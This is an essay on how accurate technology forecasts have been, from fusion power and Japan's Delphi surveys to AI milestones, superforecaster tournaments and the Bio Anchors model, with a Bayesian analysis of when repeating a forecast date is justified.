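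In IDEO's *The “used future” trap* (2025), designer Jennifer Lo's main example of a persistent old vision is the humanoid housekeeping robot, which she calls a dream of the 1960s. When Lo asks clients and students to imagine 2040, they almost always describe flying cars, corporate dystopias and neon-lit cities. When she asks what their birthday in 2040 will feel like, they talk about who will be there and what they will be doing. These are a consultant's impressions, not the results of an experiment. Her robot example also shows that an old vision is not always outdated. Three months after the article appeared, 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot at $20,000, though human operators still had to guide it through some chores.

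In *The Future Isn't What It Used To Be*, Cascio (2012) complained that futurists' lists of coming technologies had hardly changed since the early 1990s. The lists usually included molecular nanotechnology, AI and robots, 3D printers, augmented reality, very fast mobile networks, synthetic biology, life extension and space colonies. All of these had appeared in a science fiction game that Cascio worked on between 2001 and 2003. By 2026, AI, 3D printers and fast mobile networks were ordinary products, while molecular factories and space colonies still did not exist. Repeating the list was therefore not a mistake in itself, because some of the technologies did arrive.

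### How missed dates disappear

A missed date does little damage to a vision if nobody checks the forecast. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent forecasting exercises had scored them afterward, and some professionals object to scoring in principle. In *Shaping the Future*, Cuhls (2016), who manages foresight projects at a German research institute, calls the direct evaluation of such predictions "nonsense". Cuhls points out that a forecast can fail because a government changed its priorities and stopped supporting the technology.

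That is a fair objection to a bare hit rate, but graders can also record why each forecast failed, as the teams that assess Japan's national technology surveys do. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that technical problems were generally the most common reason, although cost came first in some cases. In medicine and health care, technical problems accounted for more than 75% of the failures, so few of those forecasts can have failed because a government changed its mind.

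Forecasters can also replace a missed date with a later one. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil forecast that by 2011 medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In a 2016 interview he gave the date as around 2029, and in 2024 as the early 2030s. Someone who heard only the latest forecast would have no reason to suspect an earlier one.

American life expectancy at birth rose from about 77 years in 2001 to 79 in 2024, or about one month per year. That clearly refutes the first forecast. In 2016, Kurzweil specified that he meant a person's *remaining* life expectancy, which may be a sensible clarification but makes life expectancy at birth a weaker test of the later forecasts. A treatment that helped only older people could greatly extend their remaining years while adding much less to life expectancy at birth, so the later forecasts need a different test.

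Missed dates are harder to notice when a vision changes its name. The word "nanotechnology" survived because scientists applied it to other research. Ubiquitous computing was renamed instead, and Hong describes how much of its language and many of its projects returned as "smart" devices and the "Internet of Things". In the 2000s commentators often dismissed smart machines as a flop. A few years later, others called them a major trend for 2013 and a technology that would define 2014. In 2015 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told an audience at Davos that there would be so many connected devices that "you won't even sense it". Mark Weiser had promised much the same in the early 1990s, but few people would have thought to count his missed dates against the Internet of Things.

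Vague claims last longer than precise ones because no particular event refutes them. In 1997 the host of an American television programme showed viewers holographic meetings and other prototypes, and told them that "systems like these don't exist yet, but aren't far off". The host gave no date, so the claim did not become false in any particular year. A broad vision also survives when a product based on it fails. In 2017 journalists showed that people could squeeze the juice packs for Juicero's $400 internet-connected juicer by hand. The start-up closed within months, but the market for smart devices kept growing.

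These examples show how vagueness can protect a vision, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers would have to collect vague and precise claims from the same year and count how many people were still repeating each kind after the precise ones had failed.

### How believers explain a miss

Believers who do notice a missed date can usually explain it. Philip Tetlock went back to experts on world politics whose confident forecasts had failed, and described their answers in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some said they had been "off on timing" and the event was still on its way. Others said it had almost happened. Experts who had predicted the break-up of Canada could point to 1995, when Quebec voted against independence by only 50.6% to 49.4%, and those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the attempted coup of August 1991.

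Other experts blamed an outside shock, or said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for any single result to count for much. A few said they had made the right mistake, since overestimating a danger was better than overlooking it.

Any of these explanations can be true, and the Quebec vote was close. But experts whose forecasts had come true were much less interested in how nearly they had been wrong. Tetlock had also asked some experts in advance how much a given outcome would change their minds. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied.

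Advocates of future technologies use similar defences. By revising his dates, Kurzweil in effect claims that he was off on timing, while supporters of molecular manufacturing say that the conditions for their forecast were not met because the funding never came. Tetlock's comparison suggests a way to tell whether such defences are only excuses. Forecasters who write down beforehand what delay or level of funding would count as a failure have much less room to explain the result away.

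### What audiences and funders reward

Cascio blames part of the repetition on the market for forecasts. Most futurists earn their living from clients, and businesses will pay for forecasts about technology. Technology is also easier to describe than social change, more dramatic to present, and less likely to anger anyone. Futurists can therefore repeat familiar forecasts, "confident that the audience can sing along".

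This insider's account fits the incentives, but Cascio had no figures on what clients bought. His examples of important changes that futurists had failed to imagine also show how hard it is to do better. Along with rising inequality and the Arab Spring, he listed "the death spiral of the European Union", but the EU has not collapsed and still has 27 members.

Funders may also accept a familiar promise more than once, as Weiser evidently expected when his second grant proposal moved the start of the future from 1993 to 1997. Hong compares the public to people in a waiting room. Companies and experts ask them to overlook present problems because the technology behind the door will solve them, and while the public waits, nobody has to fix those problems another way.

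### Fusion power

Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology that keeps being postponed. Fusion reactors would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun. An old joke holds that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. In a lecture on the prospects for fusion energy, Yamada (2026), a fusion researcher, discussed when it will arrive and the criticism that it is a "mirage project". Yamada warned that anyone who expects it right away is mistaken.

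In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Since then, American officials, European laboratories and the Japanese government have set target dates.

| Made in | Forecaster or planner | What would happen | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | A method of controlled fusion | By 1975 | 20 |
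| 1964 | Gordon and Helmer | Fusion is a source of energy | By 2000 | 36 |
| 1976 | US energy research agency | A demonstration reactor | 1990 to 2005, depending on funding | 14 to 29 |
| 1980 | US Congress | A demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 |
| 2012 | European fusion laboratories | Electricity from fusion | By 2050 | 38 |
| 2025 | Japanese government | A demonstration of power generation | 2030s | 5 to 14 |

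Every date up to 2005 passed without a power plant. Japan's Cabinet Office confirmed in a February 2026 paper on the state of fusion energy that nobody had yet generated electricity from fusion. But the examples do not fit the joke exactly, because their horizons range from five to 38 years and the latest is among the shortest. The table also mixes one person's prediction with official targets, and a laboratory experiment with a working plant.

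ITER is a large experimental reactor that seven partners, including the EU, Japan and the United States, are building in France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to start it up in 2016. Later schedules moved the start to 2019 and then 2025, and the Cabinet Office now gives 2035. After twenty years of work, the expected start is still nine years away, compared with ten when the agreement was signed. Part of the last delay came from the project's decision to drop a brief early test and begin with a more complete machine. Still, the original schedule was far too optimistic, even though ITER's engineers already had a detailed design.

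A conditional forecast can come to look like a broken promise when people quote its date without the budget it assumed. The American plan of 1976 set out five schedules, each tied to a level of funding. Officials expected a demonstration reactor in 1990 with the largest budget, and in 1993, 1998 or 2005 with smaller ones. If funding stayed level, they thought a practical reactor might never come. Congress did not fund the faster schedules, and by the mid-1980s inflation-adjusted spending was falling below even the level-funding case. The lack of a reactor in 1998 therefore does not show that the officials were wrong.

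### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan's record is more systematic. Since 1971 the government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years, asking experts when certain technologies will arrive over the next thirty years. The first covered 644 topics, and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys, described about 836 topics and a horizon of 2055 when it invited experts to take part in the twelfth (2024).

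Later panels have checked the old topics. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) gives the results roughly twenty years after each of the first five surveys.

| Survey | Checked in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
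| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Officials usually say that about 70% of topics were realised at least in part. A newer assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), also found about 70% for 1,596 topics from the 1990s. Those topics included 147 from the 1992 survey that earlier graders had marked as unrealised.

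The 70% counts forecasts as realised even if they came true late. Yokoo explains that the graders never compared the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to determine. Something expected in 1980 that arrived in 1995 would still count. The criteria for partial realisation were also generous. In the 2023 assessment, graders could use this category when only some parts of a topic had come true, or when the wording was unclear but the topic had been realised to some extent. At the end of 2009, graders gave partial credit to "space tourism around the earth on board a spaceship", although only a few very rich people had experienced it by then.

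Different assessments of the same survey also disagree. In 1994 graders found that 84% of the 1977 topics had come true at least in part, but Cuhls gives 68%. Technologies seldom vanish once they exist, so the lower figure probably comes from a stricter standard or from covering more of the topics. NISTEP's first assessment, for example, covered only 530 of the 644 topics from 1971.

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, but the organisers had in effect moved on to harder questions, so the fall does not show that the experts were getting worse. Of the topics that graders later assessed from the 1971 survey, about 24% were ones the experts had expected relatively soon. By 1992 the share was under 2%. Later surveys also asked more often about widespread use, which graders tend to mark as only partly realised.

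Yokoo follows some topics from survey to survey, including a treatment to stop cancer from spreading and a system to control traffic across a large city. The 1982, 1987 and 1992 surveys put the cancer question in two fields, so they produced two dates for it.

| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer | Years ahead | City traffic control | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | – | 1983 | 12 |
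| 1977 | 1993 | 16 | 1996 | 19 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 | 1997 | 15 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 | 1998 | 11 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 | 2003 | 11 |

Over fifteen years, the forecast dates for the cancer treatment slipped by fourteen years or more, so the treatment remained about as far away as before. The ninth survey, in 2010, forecast that a suitable drug would be developed in 2023 and come into general use in 2032. An assessor in 2026 might again give partial credit, because since 2018 doctors have had drugs that delay the spread of some prostate cancers, though they have no general method of preventing metastasis.

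The organisers sometimes changed the question as well as the date. In 1987 experts expected large solar cells made of amorphous silicon to convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1998, and in 1992 they moved the date to 2004. When that forecast failed, the organisers of the ninth survey kept the 20% target but allowed any thin-film material and set a new date of 2019. The change was reasonable, since buyers of solar panels care more about price and output than about the material, but it also made the target easier to meet.

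Yokoo chose these topics to illustrate postponement, but experts were too cautious about others. In 1997 they expected researchers to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. They had answered just before Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. In general, 20–30% of the topics that experts had expected to come true after the assessment date had already done so, at least in part, by then.

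Scoring past forecasts seems to have helped little in Japan. Forecasters there had been checking old surveys since about 1990, yet panels kept moving the cancer date. The checks had little effect, partly because they ignored the dates and partly because few people with power paid attention. Cuhls reports that an evaluation of the tenth survey criticised it because policymakers did not know about foresight at all. Asking experts to reconsider also changed little. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions moved the forecast dates later for about 20% of topics, but only by two or three years.

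Panels sometimes drop a vision altogether. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the topics in the Delphi surveys for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 14 in 1992, five in 2001, one in 2005 and none in 2010, then six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. A keyword search misses topics that describe the same machines in other words, but the pattern is strong, and it shows that lists of future technologies can change much more than Cascio's complaint suggests. Disappointment can also go too far, as when the organisers left AI out just before the rapid progress in neural networks that began around 2012.

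### When is it wrong to repeat a date?

A forecaster who said in 1980 that a technology would arrive in 2000 is not necessarily wrong to say in 2010 that it is still twenty years away. It depends on what the forecaster knew in 1980 and what has happened since.

Suppose that forecasters give a technology an average wait of twenty years, and forty years then pass without it. The hazard rate is the chance that it arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If the forecasters know that this rate is constant at *λ* = 1/20, or about 5% a year, the chance that nothing happens for *t* years is

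$$S(t) = e^{-t/20}$$

If the hazard is constant at *λ* = 1/20 per year, the chance that a technology has still not arrived after forty years is e^(−2), or 14%, so such a long wait is unlucky but not extraordinary. The expected further wait is still 1/*λ* = 20 years, because the chance of arrival each year doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. A forecaster in this position can honestly repeat "twenty years away" every decade, as long as the predicted date moves later too. It would also help to explain that twenty years is an average, and that the technology has an even chance of arriving within 14.

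The difficulty is knowing the hazard rate. Physicists can measure it for an atom by watching billions of others, but nobody has watched many civilisations try to build a fusion plant. A more realistic forecaster is unsure of the rate and has to learn about it from the wait. One convenient way to describe the uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which gives each possible rate *λ* a weight. With a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 20, the weight is proportional to

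$$\lambda\,e^{-20\lambda}$$

The expected wait is again twenty years. For any given *λ*, the chance of *t* empty years is e^(−*λt*). By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the old weight by this chance, which gives

$$\lambda\,e^{-20\lambda}\times e^{-\lambda t} = \lambda\,e^{-(20+t)\lambda}$$

This is another gamma distribution, with 20 + *t* in place of 20, so the expected further wait becomes 20 + *t* years. After forty years without the technology, it is sixty years. High hazard rates have become less believable, because a technology with a high rate would probably have arrived already. The median further wait is shorter, at about 25 years, because a small chance of extremely long waits raises the average. At the start, the median was about eight years.

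An honest forecaster in this position has to predict a longer remaining wait each year. Each year without an arrival moves the expected date back by two years, one because a year has passed and one because the forecaster has learned that the rate is probably lower. A forecaster who still said "twenty years away" after forty years would be ignoring that evidence.

Japan's surveys suggest that this kind of uncertainty is normal. After 18 years, 36% of the 1971 topics were unrealised. If every topic had the same constant chance of being realised each year, only about 12% would remain after 38 years. But Yokoo reports that about 30% of the topics from the first five surveys were still unrealised in 2009, and that this share does not shrink with time. Cuhls gives 31% for the 1971 survey alone. The comparison is rough because the graders' standards changed, but the gap is too large to dismiss.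 Some topics were evidently much less likely to come true than others, and some had become pointless or may never have been possible.

Forecasters should therefore allow for the possibility that nobody will ever build the thing. Suppose they give this a 20% chance at the start, and otherwise use the known hazard of 1/20. It is better to count years of serious effort, *E*, than calendar years, because a wait during which nobody tries is hardly evidence of anything. After *E* years of failure, the chance that the technology is impossible is

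$$P(\text{impossible}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-E/20}}$$

With forty years of full effort, this probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.108), or 65%. If those forty years contained only four years' worth of full effort, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.655), or 23%, barely above the initial 20%.

| Empty years | Expected wait, known hazard | Expected wait, uncertain hazard | Chance it is impossible, full effort | Chance it is impossible, one-tenth effort |
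|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 20 years | 40 years | 40% | 22% |
| 40 | 20 years | 60 years | 65% | 23% |

A forecaster who accepts that the technology may be impossible should give the chance that it arrives within a stated period, because a single expected date no longer makes sense. At the start, the technology has a 51% chance of arriving within twenty years. After forty years of full effort without success, its chance of arriving in the next twenty falls to 22%.

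Some advocates blame missed dates on a lack of effort. If forty years of work amounted to only four years of full effort, the chance of success within the next twenty years is 48% with full effort from now on, but only 7% if work continues at a tenth of that level. Advocates of molecular manufacturing who still say it is twenty years away therefore need a reason to expect full effort to be funded.

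Whether a missed date counts against a vision depends heavily on how much effort is counted as having gone into it, and believers have a motive to count very little. Drexler's supporters might leave out all the money that governments spent on nanotechnology, while a critic might include research on proteins and probe microscopes, since Drexler had named both as routes to an assembler. They could settle this only by agreeing in advance on what would count. The American fusion planners of 1976 came close to this by tying each date to a budget.

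These calculations leave out visible progress. Suppose a technology needs two successive steps, each with a constant hazard and an average wait of ten years, so the expected total wait is twenty years at the start. If researchers have completed only the first step after forty years, the expected remaining wait is ten years, however late they are. If they have completed neither, the expected wait is still twenty years, and they have good reason to doubt their estimate of the hazard.

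Fusion researchers can point to such steps. Yamada cites an experiment at the US National Ignition Facility in which 2.1 megajoules of laser energy set off a fusion reaction that released 8.6 megajoules. For decades, researchers had been unable to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. The facility was still far from producing net electricity, because the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. Supporters of molecular manufacturing can point to designed proteins, the first step of Drexler's plan, but they have no comparable result for the later step from soft machines in water to stiff ones in a vacuum. Anyone who gives a date for the factory is therefore guessing how long that step will take.

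## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the field's founders predicted achievements within ten or twenty years that took about forty or still have not happened. Since about 2020, experts and experienced forecasters have more often underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. The two periods are hard to compare because most of the recent forecasts that can already be checked covered only one to five years.

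### The founders' forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the first AI researchers, predicted at a conference that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that by then a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, another would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

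Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence. Their program, Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. But by 1967 the best chess program could beat only an ordinary club player. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, 39 years after they published their forecast.

The 1958 forecast of an important theorem took either 38 or 68 years to come true, depending on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the conjecture "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse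 them*.

Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Machines could not do this by 1985 and still can't.

People who remember only Simon's forecasts overestimate how optimistic the field was. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Their answers split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The 20-year forecast proved wrong, as did the 50-year forecast unless the language models of 2022 are judged very generously.

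### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, looks for patterns in 257 predictions about AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI.

More than a third of the 95 forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that forecasters choose such dates because they are near enough to matter to an audience, but far enough off that the forecaster will probably not have to answer for them soon. A known, constant chance of AI arriving each year could have justified repeating the same wait, but nobody knew that chance.

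The experts' dates looked much like those of the non-experts, and like the earlier dates that had already passed without human-level AI. Because human-level AI had not arrived, Armstrong and Sotala could not measure how far off the forecasts that were still open would be. They could say only that expertise made no visible difference to the pattern of dates, although this is often reported as a finding that experts were no more accurate.

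They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a popular suspicion that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. For each forecaster whose age they knew, they estimated a date of death from a standard life expectancy and subtracted it from the date predicted for AI. If the law were right, the differences would cluster just below zero, but they found no such cluster.

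AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, reanalysed the same collection a few years later. It also found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and the number of years they predicted until AI. But researchers working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, sometimes by decades. People who volunteered a forecast in public also tended to give dates up to a decade earlier than people who answered a survey, probably because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it. Any list of public statements will therefore make experts seem to expect AI sooner than they do.

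### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

By 2021 AI systems had matched radiologists in studies of particular tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms, but no system could do the whole job. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to make by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. Demand for radiologists still grew. Works in Progress reported in 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year.

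AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores Hinton's forecast about radiologists as a miss. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock heard the same "off on timing" defence from experts on world politics. The ten-year version of the forecast expired in November 2026, and hospitals were still hiring radiologists.

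Two prominent forecasts about driverless cars were too early. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In April 2017 Google's sister company Waymo began offering rides to selected families in Phoenix, but with an employee behind the wheel. It opened a service without drivers to the general public there in October 2020. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020. It started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each passenger seat.

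Hospitals were slow to adopt software that already worked on narrow tasks, whereas self-driving cars were delayed because the technology was not ready. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest, and solving those rare situations took years longer than the companies expected. Once Waymo had solved enough of them, use of its service grew quickly, reaching more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025.

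### Test scores and Olympiad gold

Machine learning researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore easy to grade.

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest that offered forecasters prizes for predicting scores on four benchmarks up to 2025. The first year's results were lopsided.

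| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best system had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, so AI made almost four years of expected progress in one year. The 50.3% came from a model that Google announced just as the first year ended. If Google had announced it a few days later, the recorded error would have been much smaller. Progress on making image classifiers hard to fool, shown in the last row, was slower than the forecasters expected.

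A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed in 2022. Tetlock helped to organise it, and 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted events up to 2100. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and their median date was 2035. The AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and their median date was 2030.

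In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two longtime AI risk researchers had thought this unlikely. In a public exchange in early 2022, Paul Christiano put the probability of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

An outcome given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 such questions, so one surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But the superforecasters' predictions were also far too low on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. These misses are not independent, since they all follow from underestimating language models. The AI experts did noticeably better, but their predictions were still too low.

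### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All the respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. For each task, respondents gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and the probability that the task would be feasible by then. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

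The survey results depend on how the organisers worded the question. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. For AI that outperforms people at everything, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to the answers and averaging those curves also require judgment.

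Some milestones have now come due.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% date | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| 2016 | Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 | About 2023 |
| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2025 |
| 2023 | Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | 2026 |
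| 2023 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 |
| 2024 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human got 90. The last milestone had the latest forecast date of the 39 tasks. As examples of it, Grace and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 thought this milestone at least as distant as those surveyed in 2023 did.

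AI solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics and reports that Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved it working with the company's internal models. The 2024 survey's forecast was 28 years too late, which became clear less than two years after its respondents answered.

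A 50% date of 2054 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities by particular years, which gives a better idea of how surprising the proofs were. In 2025 its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a 60% chance by 2040. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers, though a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Todd, a panel member who had argued in print that AI would advance quickly, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

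Todd says he was wrong because he had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. He had also doubted that the faster progress of 2024 would last, and he set his forecasts between the old trend and the new one.

### Did forecasters expect capabilities too late and adoption too early?

These cases suggest that people tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly others will use it, though both tendencies have too many exceptions to be a rule. Mathematics is an example of the first, radiology of the second, and the videophone of both.

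Many forecasters expected AI capabilities to arrive earlier than they did. Simon and Newell made this mistake with chess, Brin with driverless cars, and AI researchers in 2016 with folding laundry. More recently, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and included numbers so that readers could check it. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best system got 81%.

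Forecasters also expected AI to be adopted later than it was, at least if revenue is a fair measure of adoption. Todd reports that superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which is often called alarmist, had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected people to use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

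AI's consequences have been easier to forecast so far, mainly because little has changed. Todd finds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by 2026.

| | Expected too early | Expected too late |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chess champion, driverless cars, folding laundry, fixing software | School mathematics, Olympiad gold, famous open problems |
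| Adoption | Replacing radiologists, a million robotaxis | AI companies' revenue, use of AI at work |

The kind of task seems to matter more than whether the forecast concerns capability or adoption. Since 2020, forecasters have underestimated progress most in mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer and a system can practise on millions of problems. They have been too optimistic about machines that must deal with the physical world without making even rare serious mistakes. This fits the older finding that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about vehicles and weapons, though AI forecasts about information tasks have tended to be too cautious. However, this explanation was fitted to about a dozen cases after the fact, and it does not fit SWE-bench, where a computer checks every answer.

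Accuracy also depends on who made the forecast. AI Forecast Ledger tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. Todd scored panels and surveys instead and found that almost everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was. By his account, only the company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have done well.

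That rule would not have made Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis accurate, because the forecast was still far from coming true after five years. Todd's review covers about eighteen months of unusually fast progress, and a rule drawn from such a period may stop working when the pace changes.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most detailed long-range forecast of AI in recent years. Her report estimated that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would become affordable around 2050. Many people planned around that date.

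The model rests on a division. Developers train an AI system by running a huge number of calculations. If we can guess how many calculations transformative AI would need, and how fast the number that developers can afford is growing, we can work out when the two meet. The steps were as follows:

1. Estimate how many calculations developers could already pay for. The largest system of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³.
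2. Forecast how that number would grow, from rising budgets and cheaper chips.
3. Forecast algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers get the same result from fewer calculations. Multiplying this by the growth in the second step gives the growth of "effective compute".
4. Guess how many calculations transformative AI would need, by comparison with biology. Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors. One was the amount of computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. At the other extreme was all the computing done by every animal's nervous system in the course of evolution. Three anchors assumed an artificial network about as capable as the brain and differed in how long a task it had to attempt before learning whether it had succeeded. The last used the size of the human genome.
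5. Weight the anchors by plausibility and read off the probability that developers could afford enough calculations by each year.

If effective compute starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor of *g* each year, developers reach the required amount *R* after

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log g}$$

years. The anchors attracted most of the ridicule, especially the one based on evolution. But *R* enters only through its logarithm. At Cotra's growth rate, an error of a factor of ten in the required amount moves the date by less than two years. An error in *g* is more serious, because it changes the length of the whole journey.

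Cotra's Bio Anchors model went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on budgets and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithmic progress would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

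A simplified version shows the effect. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve factors of ten. The table varies only the assumption in its first column and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute | Years to grow by 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 30% a year, as Cotra assumed | 3.6× a year | 22 |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year | 4.7× a year | 18 |
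| Algorithms improve 200% a year, as Epoch measured | 8.3× a year | 13 |
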